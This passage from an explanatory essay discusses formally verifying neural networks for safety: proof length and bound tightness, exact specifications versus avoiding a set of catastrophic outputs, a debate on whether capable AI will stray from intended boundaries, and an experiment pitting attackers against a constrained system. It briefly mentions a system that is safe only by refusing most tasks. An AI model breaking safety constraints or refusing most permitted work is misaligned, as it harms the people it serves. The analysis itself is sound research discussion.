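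The researchers wrote 102 such proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network works, and a more accurate understanding gave better bounds. The length of a proof and the tightness of its bound are therefore a useful test of an explanation, because a wrong one gives a poor bound.

The main obstacle was leftover noise in the weights. Suppose 1,000 small errors of up to 0.01 each affect an output. If they are random, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically no more than about 0.3. Without information about their pattern, a proof must allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of 10. As with interval bounds, this overestimate grows from layer to layer, so the method works best for very small networks.

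### An exact boundary or an easier property

For general-purpose AI, much depends on how demanding the specification has to be. Suppose $f^*(x)$ is the ideal response to the input $x$. We could require the system to match it everywhere:

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

Or we could choose a set $B(x)$ that contains every catastrophic response along with many harmless ones, and require only that

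$$f(x) \notin B(x) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

The car's shield uses the second kind of condition. It sometimes brakes when a skilled driver could have swerved safely, but it doesn't require working out how the best driver would act.

AI safety researchers disagree about whether the second condition is enough. Pessimists expect training to produce a system that mostly follows the intended boundary but departs from it in odd places, as image classifiers do on adversarial examples. They argue that a powerful AI is likely to reach those places because it searches through unusual plans and creates unusual situations, and that a larger network won't eliminate all of these departures.

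Optimists reply that the system doesn't have to follow the boundary closely. They count a failure as catastrophic only if nobody could recover from it, even in a laboratory. Ordinary mistakes can go back into the training data. Many different networks would stay far from catastrophic actions, which should make one easier to find.

The pessimists' best answer is that for important work, avoiding catastrophe may not be a separate, simple task. An AI that helps to prevent a war has to judge the consequences of almost everything it does. Small decisions that each look harmless can also add up to a disaster. Taking a vote among several systems helps only if their mistakes are independent. If three systems are each wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time when their mistakes are independent, and 1% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

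The results for image classifiers support the pessimists on exact boundaries, since making LipNeXt larger barely raised its certified accuracy. They are much weaker evidence about the easier condition, because a norm-ball certificate still requires the right label for every test photo. For cars and simple robots, the optimists are clearly right that useful easy properties exist. For an AI that writes software or gives advice, nobody has yet written down a set $B(x)$ that includes all the catastrophic responses and leaves enough useful ones outside it.

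Experiments could settle part of the dispute. Researchers could train a capable system to stay well away from a clearly defined disaster in a simulated world, then measure how much useful work it can still do and how often determined attackers can make it break that constraint. If larger systems lost little usefulness and attackers stopped finding failures, the optimists' case would be much stronger, especially if a verifier could then prove that no failures remained. If attackers kept succeeding at every size, or the system became safe only by refusing most tasks, the pessimists would probably be right. The experiment would not show whether anyone can define the disasters that matter outside the simulation.
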